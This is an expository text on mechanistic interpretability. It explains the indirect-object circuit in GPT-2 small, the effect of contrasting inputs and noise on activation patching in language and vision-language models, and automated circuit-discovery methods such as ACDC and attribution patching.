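The first search used each head at END in turn as the sender and the final residual stream as the receiver. Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large effect on the logit difference. Patching 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered it, so these heads normally favour "Mary", while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it.

The first three heads give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, and called them name movers. They tested the guess in two ways. First, they compared a head's attention to a name with how strongly its output pointed in the direction that raises that name's logit. The correlation was above 0.81 over 500 samples.

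The second test leaves out attention. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, and passed the result through the final layer norm and the unembedding. This gives the logits the head would produce if it attended only to that name. A head's copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which that name was among the top five tokens. All three name movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%.

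The copy score indicates that a name mover's OV matrix copies "John" as readily as "Mary", so the matrix doesn't determine which name the head copies. That depends on where the head attends, and Wang and colleagues still had to find out what controls its attention.

Like name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to names, but they lower the logits of those names. Their copy score was 98% with the sign of the OV matrix flipped, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculated that these negative name movers hedge the prediction. Training penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a head that reduces confidence could reduce the loss when the other heads are wrong.

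Hedging may not fully explain negative movers in other models. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium and found one active negative mover, head 19.1. This head seems able to lower the logit of the subject's name directly, without interfering with the heads that promote the correct name. Such a head would help the model choose between the names, not just make it less certain.

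### The heads that steer attention away from "John"

A name mover's behaviour depends on its values, keys and query. Wang and colleagues set the values aside because the copy scores had already shown what the heads do with them. They thought the keys at "Mary" were unlikely to contain much useful information because the word comes so early in the sentence. GPT-2 is causal, so the stream at "Mary" can't encode that "John" will later occur twice. That left the query at END, where the model has read the whole sentence.

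Wang and colleagues ran path patching again, this time with the name movers' queries as receivers. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 stood out. When they patched all four paths at once, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John", so the name movers rely on the signal from these four heads to avoid the wrong name. They called the four S-inhibition heads because they inhibit attention to the subject.

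The S-inhibition heads attend from END mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. Yet they lower attention to the first "John", which they mostly don't attend to themselves. Some earlier head must therefore have written information about the first "John" at the position of the second.

### Telling the name from its position

An S-inhibition head could send a name mover two signals, which Wang and colleagues call the token signal and the position signal. The token signal identifies the name, so that the name mover avoids "John" wherever it appears. The position signal gives the location of the first "John", so that the name mover avoids that position whatever word is there. In a normal sentence, both signals steer the name mover away from the same word, so experiments on normal sentences alone cannot separate them.

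They separated the signals by taking the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences and inserting them into a run on the original sentence. All other heads before that point still processed the original, and the model recomputed everything after it. The next table gives examples of the altered sentences (with invented replacement names) and the resulting logit difference between "Mary" and "John". "Inverted" means the signal now points at "Mary" or at her position.

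| Sentence supplying the S-inhibition outputs | Token signal | Position signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went…, John gave… | Original | Original | 3.55 |
| When Alice and Tom went…, Tom gave… | Unrelated | Original | 2.45 |
| When John and Mary went…, Mary gave… | Inverted | Original | 1.77 |
| When John and Mary went…, John gave… | Original | Inverted | −0.99 |
| When Tom and Alice went…, Tom gave… | Unrelated | Inverted | −1.96 |
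| When Mary and John went…, Mary gave… | Inverted | Inverted | −3.16 |

The second row shows the effect of the position signal alone. The S-inhibition heads receive no information about "Mary" or "John", yet most of the preference for "Mary" survives because they still mark the second of the two names as the one to avoid. In the fourth row, the heads carry the right name signal but the wrong position signal, and the model prefers "John". With both signals inverted, it prefers "John" nearly as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary".

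A simple sum fits all six results with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

$$D\approx 2.31\,s_{\text{pos}}+0.99\,s_{\text{tok}}.$$

Here $s_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $s_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or inverted token signal. The position signal has more than twice the weight of the token signal. All six measured values are 0.14 to 0.45 above the formula's predictions. Part of the preference for "Mary" may reach the output without going through these four heads.

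The position signal seems to be relative, something like "the name six tokens before this one". Wang and colleagues used S-inhibition outputs from sentences with a longer opening, which shifted both occurrences of "John" but kept the distance between them the same. The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. They did not determine how the model encodes this distance or how a name mover's query uses it, which they called one of the most interesting open questions.

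The paper describes attention heads as communicating by pointer. The model passes on the position of the name "John" rather than copying the name itself forward for later heads to look for. An analyst who only checked which words a head promotes could easily miss this kind of signal.

### Where the position signal comes from

The next receivers were the S-inhibition heads' values, which carry information from the second "John". Four heads acting at that position had a clear effect. Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first. Wang and colleagues called these duplicate-token heads and tested them on sequences of 100 random tokens repeated once, with no names or grammar. Both still ranked among the three heads that attend most to the earlier copy of the current token.

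The other two heads, 5.5 and 6.9, attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John", as induction heads do. Both passed the standard test for induction heads, which uses repeated random tokens. They ranked among the top five heads for attention to the token after the earlier copy, and they raised that token's logit.

If these are true induction heads, previous-token heads should feed into their keys at "went". Path patching to those keys identified heads 4.11 and 2.2, which also had the model's two highest previous-token scores on random sequences. Olsson and colleagues had seen signs in GPT-2 of another arrangement, in which heads act on the induction heads' queries. Wang and colleagues tested for this too and found no significant effect.

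An induction head that attends to "went" would ordinarily help to predict "went" as the next word, which would be useless here. The S-inhibition heads instead use its output as a signal that "John" has occurred before, and where. To check this, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with those from sentences with an altered position signal. The logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When the replacement outputs came from sentences with a different repeated name at the same positions, it fell by less than 8% as much.

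So the position signal starts in the duplicate-token and induction heads, and the token signal must come from somewhere else. The most likely source is the second "John", whose embedding is in the residual stream that the S-inhibition heads read. Wang and colleagues did not test this.

A separate search through the S-inhibition heads' keys added 5.8, 5.9 and 0.10, which have less distinct attention patterns. Head 5.8 attends more to "went" than to the other words, but with a weight below 0.1. Head 0.10 attends to the first "John" and to words in between, and it did not stand out in the random-token test. Wang and colleagues classed the three heads as "fuzzy" induction and duplicate-token heads and suggested that they amplify the position signal. The evidence for these heads is much weaker than for the others in the same classes.

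### Removing the name movers barely matters

Most classes in the circuit contain several heads that do nearly the same job. Wang and colleagues ablated all three known name movers at once to check whether they had missed any. The logit difference dropped by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail at the task.

Path patching on the altered model showed that other heads had compensated for the loss. Heads that had contributed a little to the right answer became the main contributors. The negative name movers also became less negative, and head 10.7 switched to favouring "Mary". Wang and colleagues identified eight heads that now had an effect above 2% and didn't already belong to another class, and named them backup name movers. They acknowledge that the threshold was arbitrary.

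The label "backup" reflects how the eight heads were selected more than any common mechanism. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) look like ordinary name movers. Two more attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both, while 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and copies that. Head 9.7 attends to the second "John"; it copies the name according to the main text, but writes negatively according to an appendix.

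Ranking groups of heads by how much damage their removal does would have put the name movers near the bottom, even though they write most of the answer in the intact model. Path patching found them because it holds all other heads fixed, so none can compensate. When a model has backups, ablation can give very different results from path patching, because it measures what the model can do without a component rather than what the component contributes when everything else is working as usual.

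Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so trains it to work without them. Informal evidence suggests that this is at most part of the explanation. In *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, which studies a public model of the same size trained without dropout, compensation still seems to occur, but to a lesser extent.

### A sentence that confuses the circuit

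If the model rejects "John" because the name occurs twice, then repeating "Mary" should also cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that repeats "Mary", as in "Mary and John went to the store. Mary had a good day. John gave a drink to". A human reader still answers "Mary" without difficulty.

When an extra sentence repeated "Mary", GPT-2 small incorrectly ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7% on the normal sentences, and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the model made this error only 0.4% of the time, and the logit difference rose slightly to 3.64. The increase in errors therefore came from repeating "Mary" rather than from adding a sentence.

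This is good evidence that the model relies on detecting repeats. It also shows that the three-step algorithm is incomplete. When both names occur more than once, step 2 removes both and leaves nothing to output, yet the model still preferred the right name about three times in four. The S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", and Wang and colleagues said they didn't fully understand what happens next. They also conceded that, with enough effort, someone could have found these sentences without knowing about the circuit.

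### What the circuit leaves out

All 26 components are attention heads. Wang and colleagues focused on them because the task requires moving information between positions. The MLPs are also essential. Ablating the first MLP layer reversed the sign of the logit difference. Ablating any one of the other MLP layers had little effect, but ablating all of them together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so "John" received the higher logit. The MLPs stay intact when the circuit is run, but the circuit does not explain what they do. They may play a larger role in some models. The full title of *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* describes that model as doing the task "via composition of MLPs".

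Wang and colleagues also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", which is how these heads connect the early heads to the late ones. They left out some checks for lack of time. For the duplicate-token heads, they did not examine whether the QK matrix detects matching tokens or whether the OV matrix copies positions. For the induction heads, they did not repeat the detailed weight analysis that Elhage and colleagues had done in smaller models, or find out how the output comes to work as a pointer.

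It was also unclear whether larger models use the same circuit. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads acting directly on the logits, but not all of them attended to the two names. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* later found the circuit's main sequence in that model: duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repeated name, inhibition heads pass this information on, and mover heads avoid that name. The paper also argues that part of the circuit is a more general procedure for copying one item from a list of candidates. If so, "indirect object identification" is an accurate name for the task but too narrow for what these heads do.

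### Preferring "Mary" to "John" is not the same as answering "Mary"

The 99.3% figure is based on a comparison of only two words. In an invented example, the model might give "the" a logit of 16, "Mary" 15 and "John" 11. The logit difference would be +4 in Mary's favor, but the model would predict "the" as the next word.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, scored GPT-2 small on the text it generates. They generated 300 sentences of the same kind, let the model continue each with its most likely tokens, and counted a success only if the first word was exactly the right name. The model succeeded on 239, or 79.7%. Over five randomly generated sets of sentences, accuracy ranged from 79.7% to 85.7%. They describe their result as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but those earlier figures measure different things. Wang and colleagues'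 99.3% comes from comparing two names, and their 49% is an average probability.

Most of the failures came from sentences whose object was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of these 45 sentences, compared with 19 of the 255 that used the other seven objects. Across the five sets, the failure rate for "the keys" ranged from 75% to 93.3%. By this measure, the objects in these templates aren't interchangeable, though they are supposed to be.

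The circuit may still work on "the keys". The scoring counts both "John" and "the" as wrong answers, but "John gave the keys to the" is natural English, and the model may well rank "the" first while still favouring "Mary" over "John". Measuring the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" on those 45 sentences would settle the matter.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi instead looked for an internal cause using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the residual stream as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Of the 24,576 features at layer 8, the one that best distinguished failures from successes was labeled "cryptographic keys". It was about 56 times as active on failed sentences as on successful ones, which suggested that the model was representing house keys as encryption keys.

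The explanation failed the researchers' own checks. Removing the feature from the stream at every position should have raised accuracy on the "keys" sentences, but it lowered accuracy from 6.7% to 4.4%. In the other four sets of sentences, a different feature ranked first. The original feature probably just registers the word "keys". A simple classifier could also predict failure as well from the raw residual stream as from the 100 best features, so translating the stream into features helped to describe the failures but not to predict them.

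The audit does make it clearer that Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. Their method could not have shown why the model produces a name at all. Patching tests only what differs between two inputs, and the sentences with three unrelated names need a name after "to", as the originals do.

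## Choosing the contrasting inputs, in text and in images

Patching tests only what differs between two inputs, so changing the contrasting input can change which heads an experiment finds, even for the same task. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the search for indirect-object heads in GPT-2 small. They patched one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the average. They detected at most one of the three name movers when they changed only the second "John", but almost every variant of the method detected all three when they instead changed the two names in the opening clause. In their view, changing those names shows where the model processes the names themselves, which name movers do when they copy one of them to the output.

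### Three ways to change one sentence

Researchers have used three kinds of contrast on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Contrast | Contrasting sentence | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | When Mary and John went…, [noise] gave… | The giver's name, and with it the repetition | Both names in the opening clause, and the sentence form |
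| Swapped name | When Mary and John went…, Mary gave… | The information that John is the giver | Both names, a repetition, and the sentence form |
| Three random names | When Alice and Tom went…, Paul gave… | "Mary", "John" and the repetition | The sentence form and the need for a name |

The swap gives the contrasting sentence its own correct answer, "John", so a component patched between the two sentences can carry evidence for "John" as well as lack evidence for "Mary". With three random names, "Alice" and "Tom" are equally good answers, so patching mostly shows what the model loses. However, the swap would miss a component that signals only that some name has occurred twice, because that is true of both sentences.

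The choice of contrasting input also limits the choice of score. Zhang and Nanda found that the average probability of the original answer was 0.13 with noise on the second name, 0.03 with the swap, and only 0.0005 with three random names. A negative name mover lowers this probability, but 0.0005 can hardly fall further. With three random names, they detected neither of the two negative name movers by probability, but could still detect them by logit difference, which has no lower bound.

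### Noise and the recall of facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the noise method, which they called causal tracing, to find where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts. The method is activation patching in the denoising direction, with noise instead of a second prompt. For example, the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" should continue with "Seattle". They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", with three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings. They then restored activations from the normal run, one token and layer at a time.

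If $P_*$ is the probability of the right answer in the noised run and $P_{*,h}$ its probability after restoring activation $h$, the indirect effect of $h$ is

$$\mathrm{IE}(h)=P_{*,h}-P_*.$$

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), noise on the same subject cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, Meng and colleagues found that the average probability of the correct answer fell from 27.0% to 8.47%. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. At that token, restoring MLP outputs brought back at most 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs at most 1.6. Both figures come from restoring ten adjacent layers at once, because restoring a single output had almost no effect. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve what the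 model knows about a subject when it processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention then carries the result to the end of the prompt. They saw a similar pattern in models with 6 and 20 billion parameters.

Zhang and Nanda repeated the test on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts that swap one subject for another, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. The clear peak around layer 16 nearly disappeared. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with the swap. This may be partly because the swap keeps everything the two subjects share. With either prompt, the model represents the subject as a famous structure in a European city, so patching can't show where it computes that.

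More seriously, Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the mechanism under study. On normal indirect-object sentences, the name movers gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. With noise on the second "John", they gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. After a swap, they attended strongly to the name that had been wrong in the normal sentence. Restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads fully recovered the model's preference for the right name after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. Head 0.10, which reads the noised embedding almost directly, appeared to hurt performance in the noised runs, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helped with the task.

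They call this evidence tentative and don't claim that results from noise are illusory. For some arithmetic tasks, the swap gave the sharper peak. They still recommend swaps wherever possible, and noise only where tokens don't line up or have no natural counterpart.

Noise is still common. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes noise of the same strength and finds the same two sites in four models: MLPs at the subject's last token, and attention at the answer position in the upper layers. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) also uses noise, but takes the sensible precautions of using a logit difference as the score and testing layers on different facts from those used to select them.

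### Noise on an image: tracing through BLIP

Tokens have no natural counterpart in images. Replacing a dog with a cat in a photograph changes many pixels, and the encoder spreads the change over many image tokens. Two separate photographs of a dog and a cat usually also differ in background, light and framing, and patching will pick up all of these differences. Noise is easy to apply to any image, but it damages colours, shapes and layout at once. Giving the same task once as text and once as an image raises further problems, which are discussed later.

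Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, took that route and built what they describe as the first causal-tracing tool for a vision-language model. BLIP answers questions in three stages. An image encoder turns the picture into 577 vectors, a question encoder reads the question and draws in the image through cross-attention, and a decoder writes the answer. They corrupted the 577 vectors, left the question unchanged, and restored the output of one layer at one token, in either the question encoder or the decoder. Their score is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

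$$\Gamma=\frac{P_{\text{restored}}-P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

The questions came from COCO-QA, a set of questions about photographs, each with a one-word answer. BLIP got 80.23% of the colour questions right, but only 26.30% of the location questions and 3.27% of the counting questions. The counting score was low partly because BLIP wrote numbers as digits. Palit and colleagues therefore used only colour questions, such as "What is the color of the animal?"

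On average over 200 questions, only the last of the question encoder's 12 layers had much effect. In the decoder, the last three layers mattered most. Palit and colleagues suggested that BLIP might process vision and language separately until the end, or that the last layers might override earlier ones that also matter.

BLIP's design supports the second explanation, because every layer of the question encoder has its own cross-attention to the image. If the analyst restores a state at layer 5, the next six layers all attend to the corrupted image again and can overwrite the restored state. Only a state restored at the last layer has no later layers to overwrite it, so late layers would look important even if BLIP had computed the colour much earlier.

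The researchers were also puzzled that more noise did not steadily lower performance. As the noise factor ν increased from 0.1 to 30, average recovery fell at first and then levelled off, and at a few settings it was negative. They chose ν = 5 as a compromise between noise too weak to matter and too strong to undo.

The way they made the noise may explain some of this. They drew a value ε from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation ν, then multiplied every patch vector by it. If ε is a single number per image, as their description suggests, it rescales the vectors and sometimes reverses their sign, but keeps the proportions between them. Even with a large ν, some values of ε will be close to 1 and leave the image almost intact. The total damage would then depend on the values drawn as well as on ν.

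### Changing the question and keeping the image

In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) tried noise on LLaVA and a multimodal version of Phi-2. These models use 576 and 729 image tokens, whereas the subject of a factual sentence usually has fewer than five. After the team added noise to all the image tokens and to the words that refer to the picture, restoring even ten layers at a time recovered nothing.

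In one study, researchers kept the image and changed the question. For a picture of the Space Needle, the original question was "Which city is this building located in?" and the answer was "Seattle". In the contrasting run, they replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal", so that the model no longer needed the picture. They then copied activations from the original run into the contrasting run, layer by layer, and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered. Their test set of 9,700 questions covers general knowledge, film directors, and facts about people and places.

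In LLaVA-7B, the MLPs in layers 1 to 4 had the largest effects. In the text model it builds on, the effective MLPs were in layers 4 to 7 when the model was tested on text versions of the factual questions. Restoring a single layer was enough to produce effects in LLaVA, although restoring three at a time gave more consistent results. The text model needed at least five. Basu and colleagues concluded that multimodal models retrieve stored facts from earlier layers than text models do. When a question also contained a textual condition, such as the year of a film, the effects at that condition's tokens spread over early and middle layers, and producing them required restoring at least six layers at a time.

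A possible, less striking reading of the contrast is that the two ranges of layers reflect different tasks. The two multimodal runs share the same picture and differ only in whether the question says "this building" or "Taj Mahal". In LLaVA the image tokens come before the question and can't attend to it, so their activations are identical in both runs. An early MLP at "this building" could restore the answer just by marking those words as a reference to the picture. Later layers might then identify the building as the Space Needle and retrieve its location, Seattle. In the text-only comparison, the replaced words name the subject, so restoring them brings back different information.

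Basu and colleagues also edited the weights of an early MLP layer to correct about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly. The average probability of the right answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82. This shows that editing an early layer can insert a fact, but not that the model normally stores such facts there. Edits to middle and later layers also worked, but less well.

To see how the image reaches the early layers, they measured how much each image token contributes through attention. The largest contributions came from the last 36 or so of LLaVA's 576 image tokens, in the first attention layer. Attention in layers 16 and 17 then carried information from the referring words to the end of the question. They did not block these routes, so the measurements don't establish whether the answer depends on them.

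### Pairs of images that differ in one property

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, looked for an image version of the swapped word. Their method, NOTICE, pairs two images that have most of their meaning in common and differ in one property, such as a child crossing a street and a lady crossing a street. They used three tasks:

- SVO-Probes, with pairs that differ in the subject, the verb or the object of a caption.
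- MIT-States, with pairs that differ in the colour, shape or texture of a thing, or in a similar state.
- A set of small greyscale photographs of faces, with pairs that show opposing emotions.

In each task, BLIP must choose which of two words fits an image. For the image contrast, Golovanevsky and colleagues kept this question and replaced the image with its paired image. For the text contrast, they kept the image and replaced both answer options with words from another example. They used 500 examples per task, with the right option first in half of them. They selected only examples that BLIP had answered correctly, which matters because its overall accuracy was only 16.1% on SVO-Probes, 44.6% on MIT-States and 66.1% on faces. BLIP never got "disgusted" or "fearful" right, so the face results cover five emotions.

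They also ran BLIP with noise for comparison. Patching MLPs with noised images identified only the last layer as important, much as in the earlier BLIP study. With image pairs, the middle layers mattered, and the strongest cross-attention effects were mostly in layer 3. Golovanevsky and colleagues consider the image pairs more reliable because their results resemble those from text swaps and agree with the middle-layer result for GPT-2 XL. The agreement with GPT-2 XL is weak support, since that result itself came from noise, and the middle-layer peak nearly disappeared when Zhang and Nanda used swaps.

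Next, they patched BLIP's cross-attention heads one at a time and kept those whose effect on the logit difference was more than two standard deviations from the average. At least one head will almost always pass a threshold like this, so the better evidence is that three heads passed it on every task.

| Head | Passed the threshold with | Where it attends | Proposed function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Image and text changes, all tasks | The part of the image a word names; the mouth, for emotions | Object detection |
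| 5.3 | Image changes in all tasks, text changes in two | Away from the named object and towards outlier patches | Object suppression (outlier suppression for faces) |
| 0.11 | Text changes only | Evenly over the image, except for outlier patches | Outlier suppression |

Outlier patches are parts of the image that attract very high attention although they show nothing relevant. The proposed functions are based on where the heads attend. Attention patterns are enough to suggest a function, but they don't show what the heads write or which later components use that output.

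On SVO-Probes and MIT-States, changing the image affected the logit difference by up to 20%, compared with about 6% for changing the text. Golovanevsky and colleagues took this as a sign that BLIP may rely more on the image than on the text. But the image change alters one property of a scene, while the text change replaces both answer options. These changes may differ in size, so a different pair of contrasts could give a different ratio.

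LLaVA has no cross-attention, so they patched its ordinary attention heads. Patching at the correct answer word in the question did almost nothing. The largest average effect was 0.016, and no head stood out on every task. Patching at the marker that opens the assistant's reply gave effects as high as 0.4, and six heads stood out on every task by the count in an appendix, mostly in layers 14 to 18. An analyst who had patched only at the answer word would therefore have concluded that LLaVA's heads hardly matter. The six heads mainly suppressed outlier patches. None of them linked the answer word or the reply marker to the relevant part of the image, as head 3.0 does in BLIP.

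So far, the known similarities between the suppression heads and the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small are their names and a general filtering role: both keep attention off something that might otherwise draw it. Wang and colleagues used path patching to show that an S-inhibition head makes other heads attend less to "John". Head 5.3 in BLIP directs its own attention away from the object, and nobody has shown that it redirects another head. One could test this by checking whether the output of head 5.3 changes the attention of later heads.

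The paired photographs can also differ in more than the intended property. Two photographs whose captions share a verb and an object can show different streets, for example. Golovanevsky and colleagues tried to make closer pairs by having Stable Diffusion, an image generator, repaint part of the original photograph. Some results were good, but others changed much more than intended. The researchers list the effort of finding suitable pairs as the method's main limitation.

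### Checking a pair: a dog and a cat on the same sofa

Suppose an analyst wants to know how a VLM names an animal. Image A shows a dog on a sofa. An image editor replaces the dog with a cat to make image B, and the question is "Is the animal on the sofa a dog or a cat?" (Researchers have also used edits to one region of an image to study safety judgements.) Before trusting any patching result, the analyst can work through these checks, shown here with invented numbers for a model that puts image tokens into the text sequence:

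1. Compare the images by eye. The sofa, light and framing should match, and the cat should cover about the same area as the dog.
2. Fix the image size and cropping, so that both images give the same number of tokens and the animal falls on the same ones.
3. Run both images without patching. The logit of "dog" minus the logit of "cat" might be +6 for A and −5 for B, a gap of 11. Check too that the model really answers with one of these words.
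4. Reverse the two options in the question. The model should still choose "dog" for A and "cat" for B.
5. Make a control image C, in which the same editor replaces the dog with another dog. Its score should stay close to +6, and patching from C into A should do little.
6. Replace all of A's image tokens with B's before the first decoder layer. The score must now be −5, because the decoder receives exactly the input it gets from B. Any other value means a mistake in the code.
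7. Select components on some pairs and test them on others.

A bad pair often produces a small gap between the two scores. If B scores +4 instead of −5, the model may still detect a dog, or the edit may have produced something that is neither animal. The gap is then only 2, so a random shift of 0.5 looks like a 25% recovery. Recovery scores far below 0 or above 1 are another sign that the gap is too small to divide by.

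If the control image scores +2, the editing alone has lowered the score by 4 points. Some of the components that seem to distinguish dogs from cats may then be responding to blurred edges or an odd texture. Large effects at image tokens far from the animal can mean that the editor also changed the background, but they can also arise because the encoder mixes information across the picture. The analyst can compare them with the effects at the same tokens when patching from C. If every new pair gives a different set of components, each pair probably contains its own accidental differences.

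Even a pair that passes every check tests only one distinction. Dogs and cats differ in ears, fur and posture, so a component that detects pointed ears may look like one that detects cats. To find a component that detects any kind of animal, the analyst needs a different contrast, such as the dog on the sofa and the same sofa with a cushion instead of the dog.

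## Scoring every component without patching each one

Patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads once takes 144 runs of the model per pair of sentences. The 4B version of Gemma 3 has 34 layers with 10,240 MLP neurons each, and an image adds 256 token positions, so there are about 89 million combinations of neuron and image token. At ten runs a second, patching each one for a single pair of images would take 103 days, and an analyst would normally want to average over many pairs.

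Researchers first automated the patching experiments, which saved them time but not much computation. They then developed gradient-based estimates, which score all components after a handful of runs but can be badly wrong about individual ones.

### ACDC: removing edges one at a time

With path patching, the analyst has to choose which receiver to examine at each stage. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) turned that search into an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It works on edges, the connections from one component's output to another's input. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately.

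The analyst supplies a set of normal inputs, a matching set of counterfactual inputs and a threshold τ. ACDC then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the counterfactual inputs and save every component's output.
2. Start at the logits. Pick one incoming edge and replace what it carries with the counterfactual value, leaving the sender's other edges alone.
3. Compare the resulting predictions with those of the intact model. If the gap has grown by less than τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
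4. After testing all edges into that component, move to the next one back, and continue until the input.

Conmy and colleagues usually measured the gap by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens and is zero only when the two sets of predictions are identical. With $G$ for the full model, $H$ for the edges still present and $e$ for the edge under test, ACDC removes $e$ if

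$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H\setminus e)-D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau.$$

The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total. A thousand removals that each add 0.001 to the gap all fall below a threshold of 0.01, but together they leave a gap of 1.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC by comparing its results with circuits that people had found by hand. One of these circuits handles prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of them in the hand-found circuit. That circuit has 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' reconstruction, so ACDC recovered only about a quarter of it, but it found all five types of component.

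On the indirect-object task, ACDC kept nine heads, all of them among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. The run took eight minutes on one A100 GPU, with 50 sentences from a single template. ACDC missed the negative name movers at a threshold of 0.0575. It found them when the threshold was lowered to about 0.004, but it also kept several heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed. Comparing the result with the hand-found circuit can't show whether those extra heads are mistakes or parts of the circuit that the manual search missed.

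The results also depended heavily on the score. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference instead of KL divergence, no threshold recovered the negative name movers. Removing such a head raises the logit difference, so the rule counts the removal as harmless. Agreement with the hand-found circuits also fell, on a scale where 1 means that ACDC separates circuit edges from other edges perfectly and 0.5 is chance. On the indirect-object task, it fell from 0.87 to 0.59. On the number task, where they replaced KL divergence with the total probability of the right numbers minus that of the wrong ones, it fell from 0.85 to 0.46.

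Backup components cause a different problem. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer. ACDC drops the first one it tests, because the other still produces the answer. It then keeps the second, because nothing is left to compensate for its loss. The final circuit therefore contains only the head that ACDC tested second.

ACDC runs a forward pass over the whole set of inputs for every edge it tests. On GPT-2 small, runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so treating single neurons as components would be infeasible in a model the size of Gemma 3.

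### Attribution patching: one gradient instead of many runs

A gradient gives the rate at which a quantity changes when something it depends on changes slightly. Training uses a backward pass through the model to compute gradients for the weights. A backward pass can also give the gradient of the logit difference with respect to every activation. Neel Nanda proposed using these gradients to estimate the results of patching, a method he called attribution patching. If component $u$ has activation $a_u$ on the normal input and $a'_u$ on the counterfactual input, then patching it should change the logit difference $L$ by approximately

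$$\hat{\Delta}_u=(a'_u-a_u)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_u},$$

with the gradient taken from the normal run. For example, if a neuron's activation is 3 on the normal input and 1 on the counterfactual, and the gradient is 0.4, the estimate is −2 × 0.4 = −0.8.

Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components it scores. Storing one number for each of Gemma 3's 89 million neuron positions takes only 178 megabytes at two bytes per number. Conmy and colleagues point out that Michel, Levy and Neubig used a similar score in 2019 to decide which attention heads to prune to make a model smaller. If counterfactual activations replace the zeros, that score is the same as attribution patching's except that it ignores the sign.

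Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the method to edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores each edge by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. GPT-2 small has 157 senders (144 heads, 12 MLP layers and the embedding) and 445 receiving inputs, so a few hundred vectors are enough to score all of its edges, which number about 32,000. EAP then ranks the edges by the size of their scores and keeps the top *k*.

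On two of three tasks, EAP matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC did. This is surprising, because EAP only approximates the patching experiments that ACDC carries out, and the approximation was poor. When Syed and colleagues compared the two sets of edge scores in a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, EAP's estimates accounted for only 27% of the variance in the real effects. They concluded from the fitted line's slope of 0.53 that EAP overstates effects about twofold. But when two sets of scores are this weakly correlated, an ordinary regression line has a slope of about 0.5 even if both sets are equally spread out, so the slope doesn't show a general overstatement.

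They did find individual edges that EAP clearly overestimated. In one case, as they gradually moved an edge's value from normal to counterfactual, the logit difference rose quickly at first and then more slowly. EAP extrapolates from the initial rate, so it overestimated the total change.

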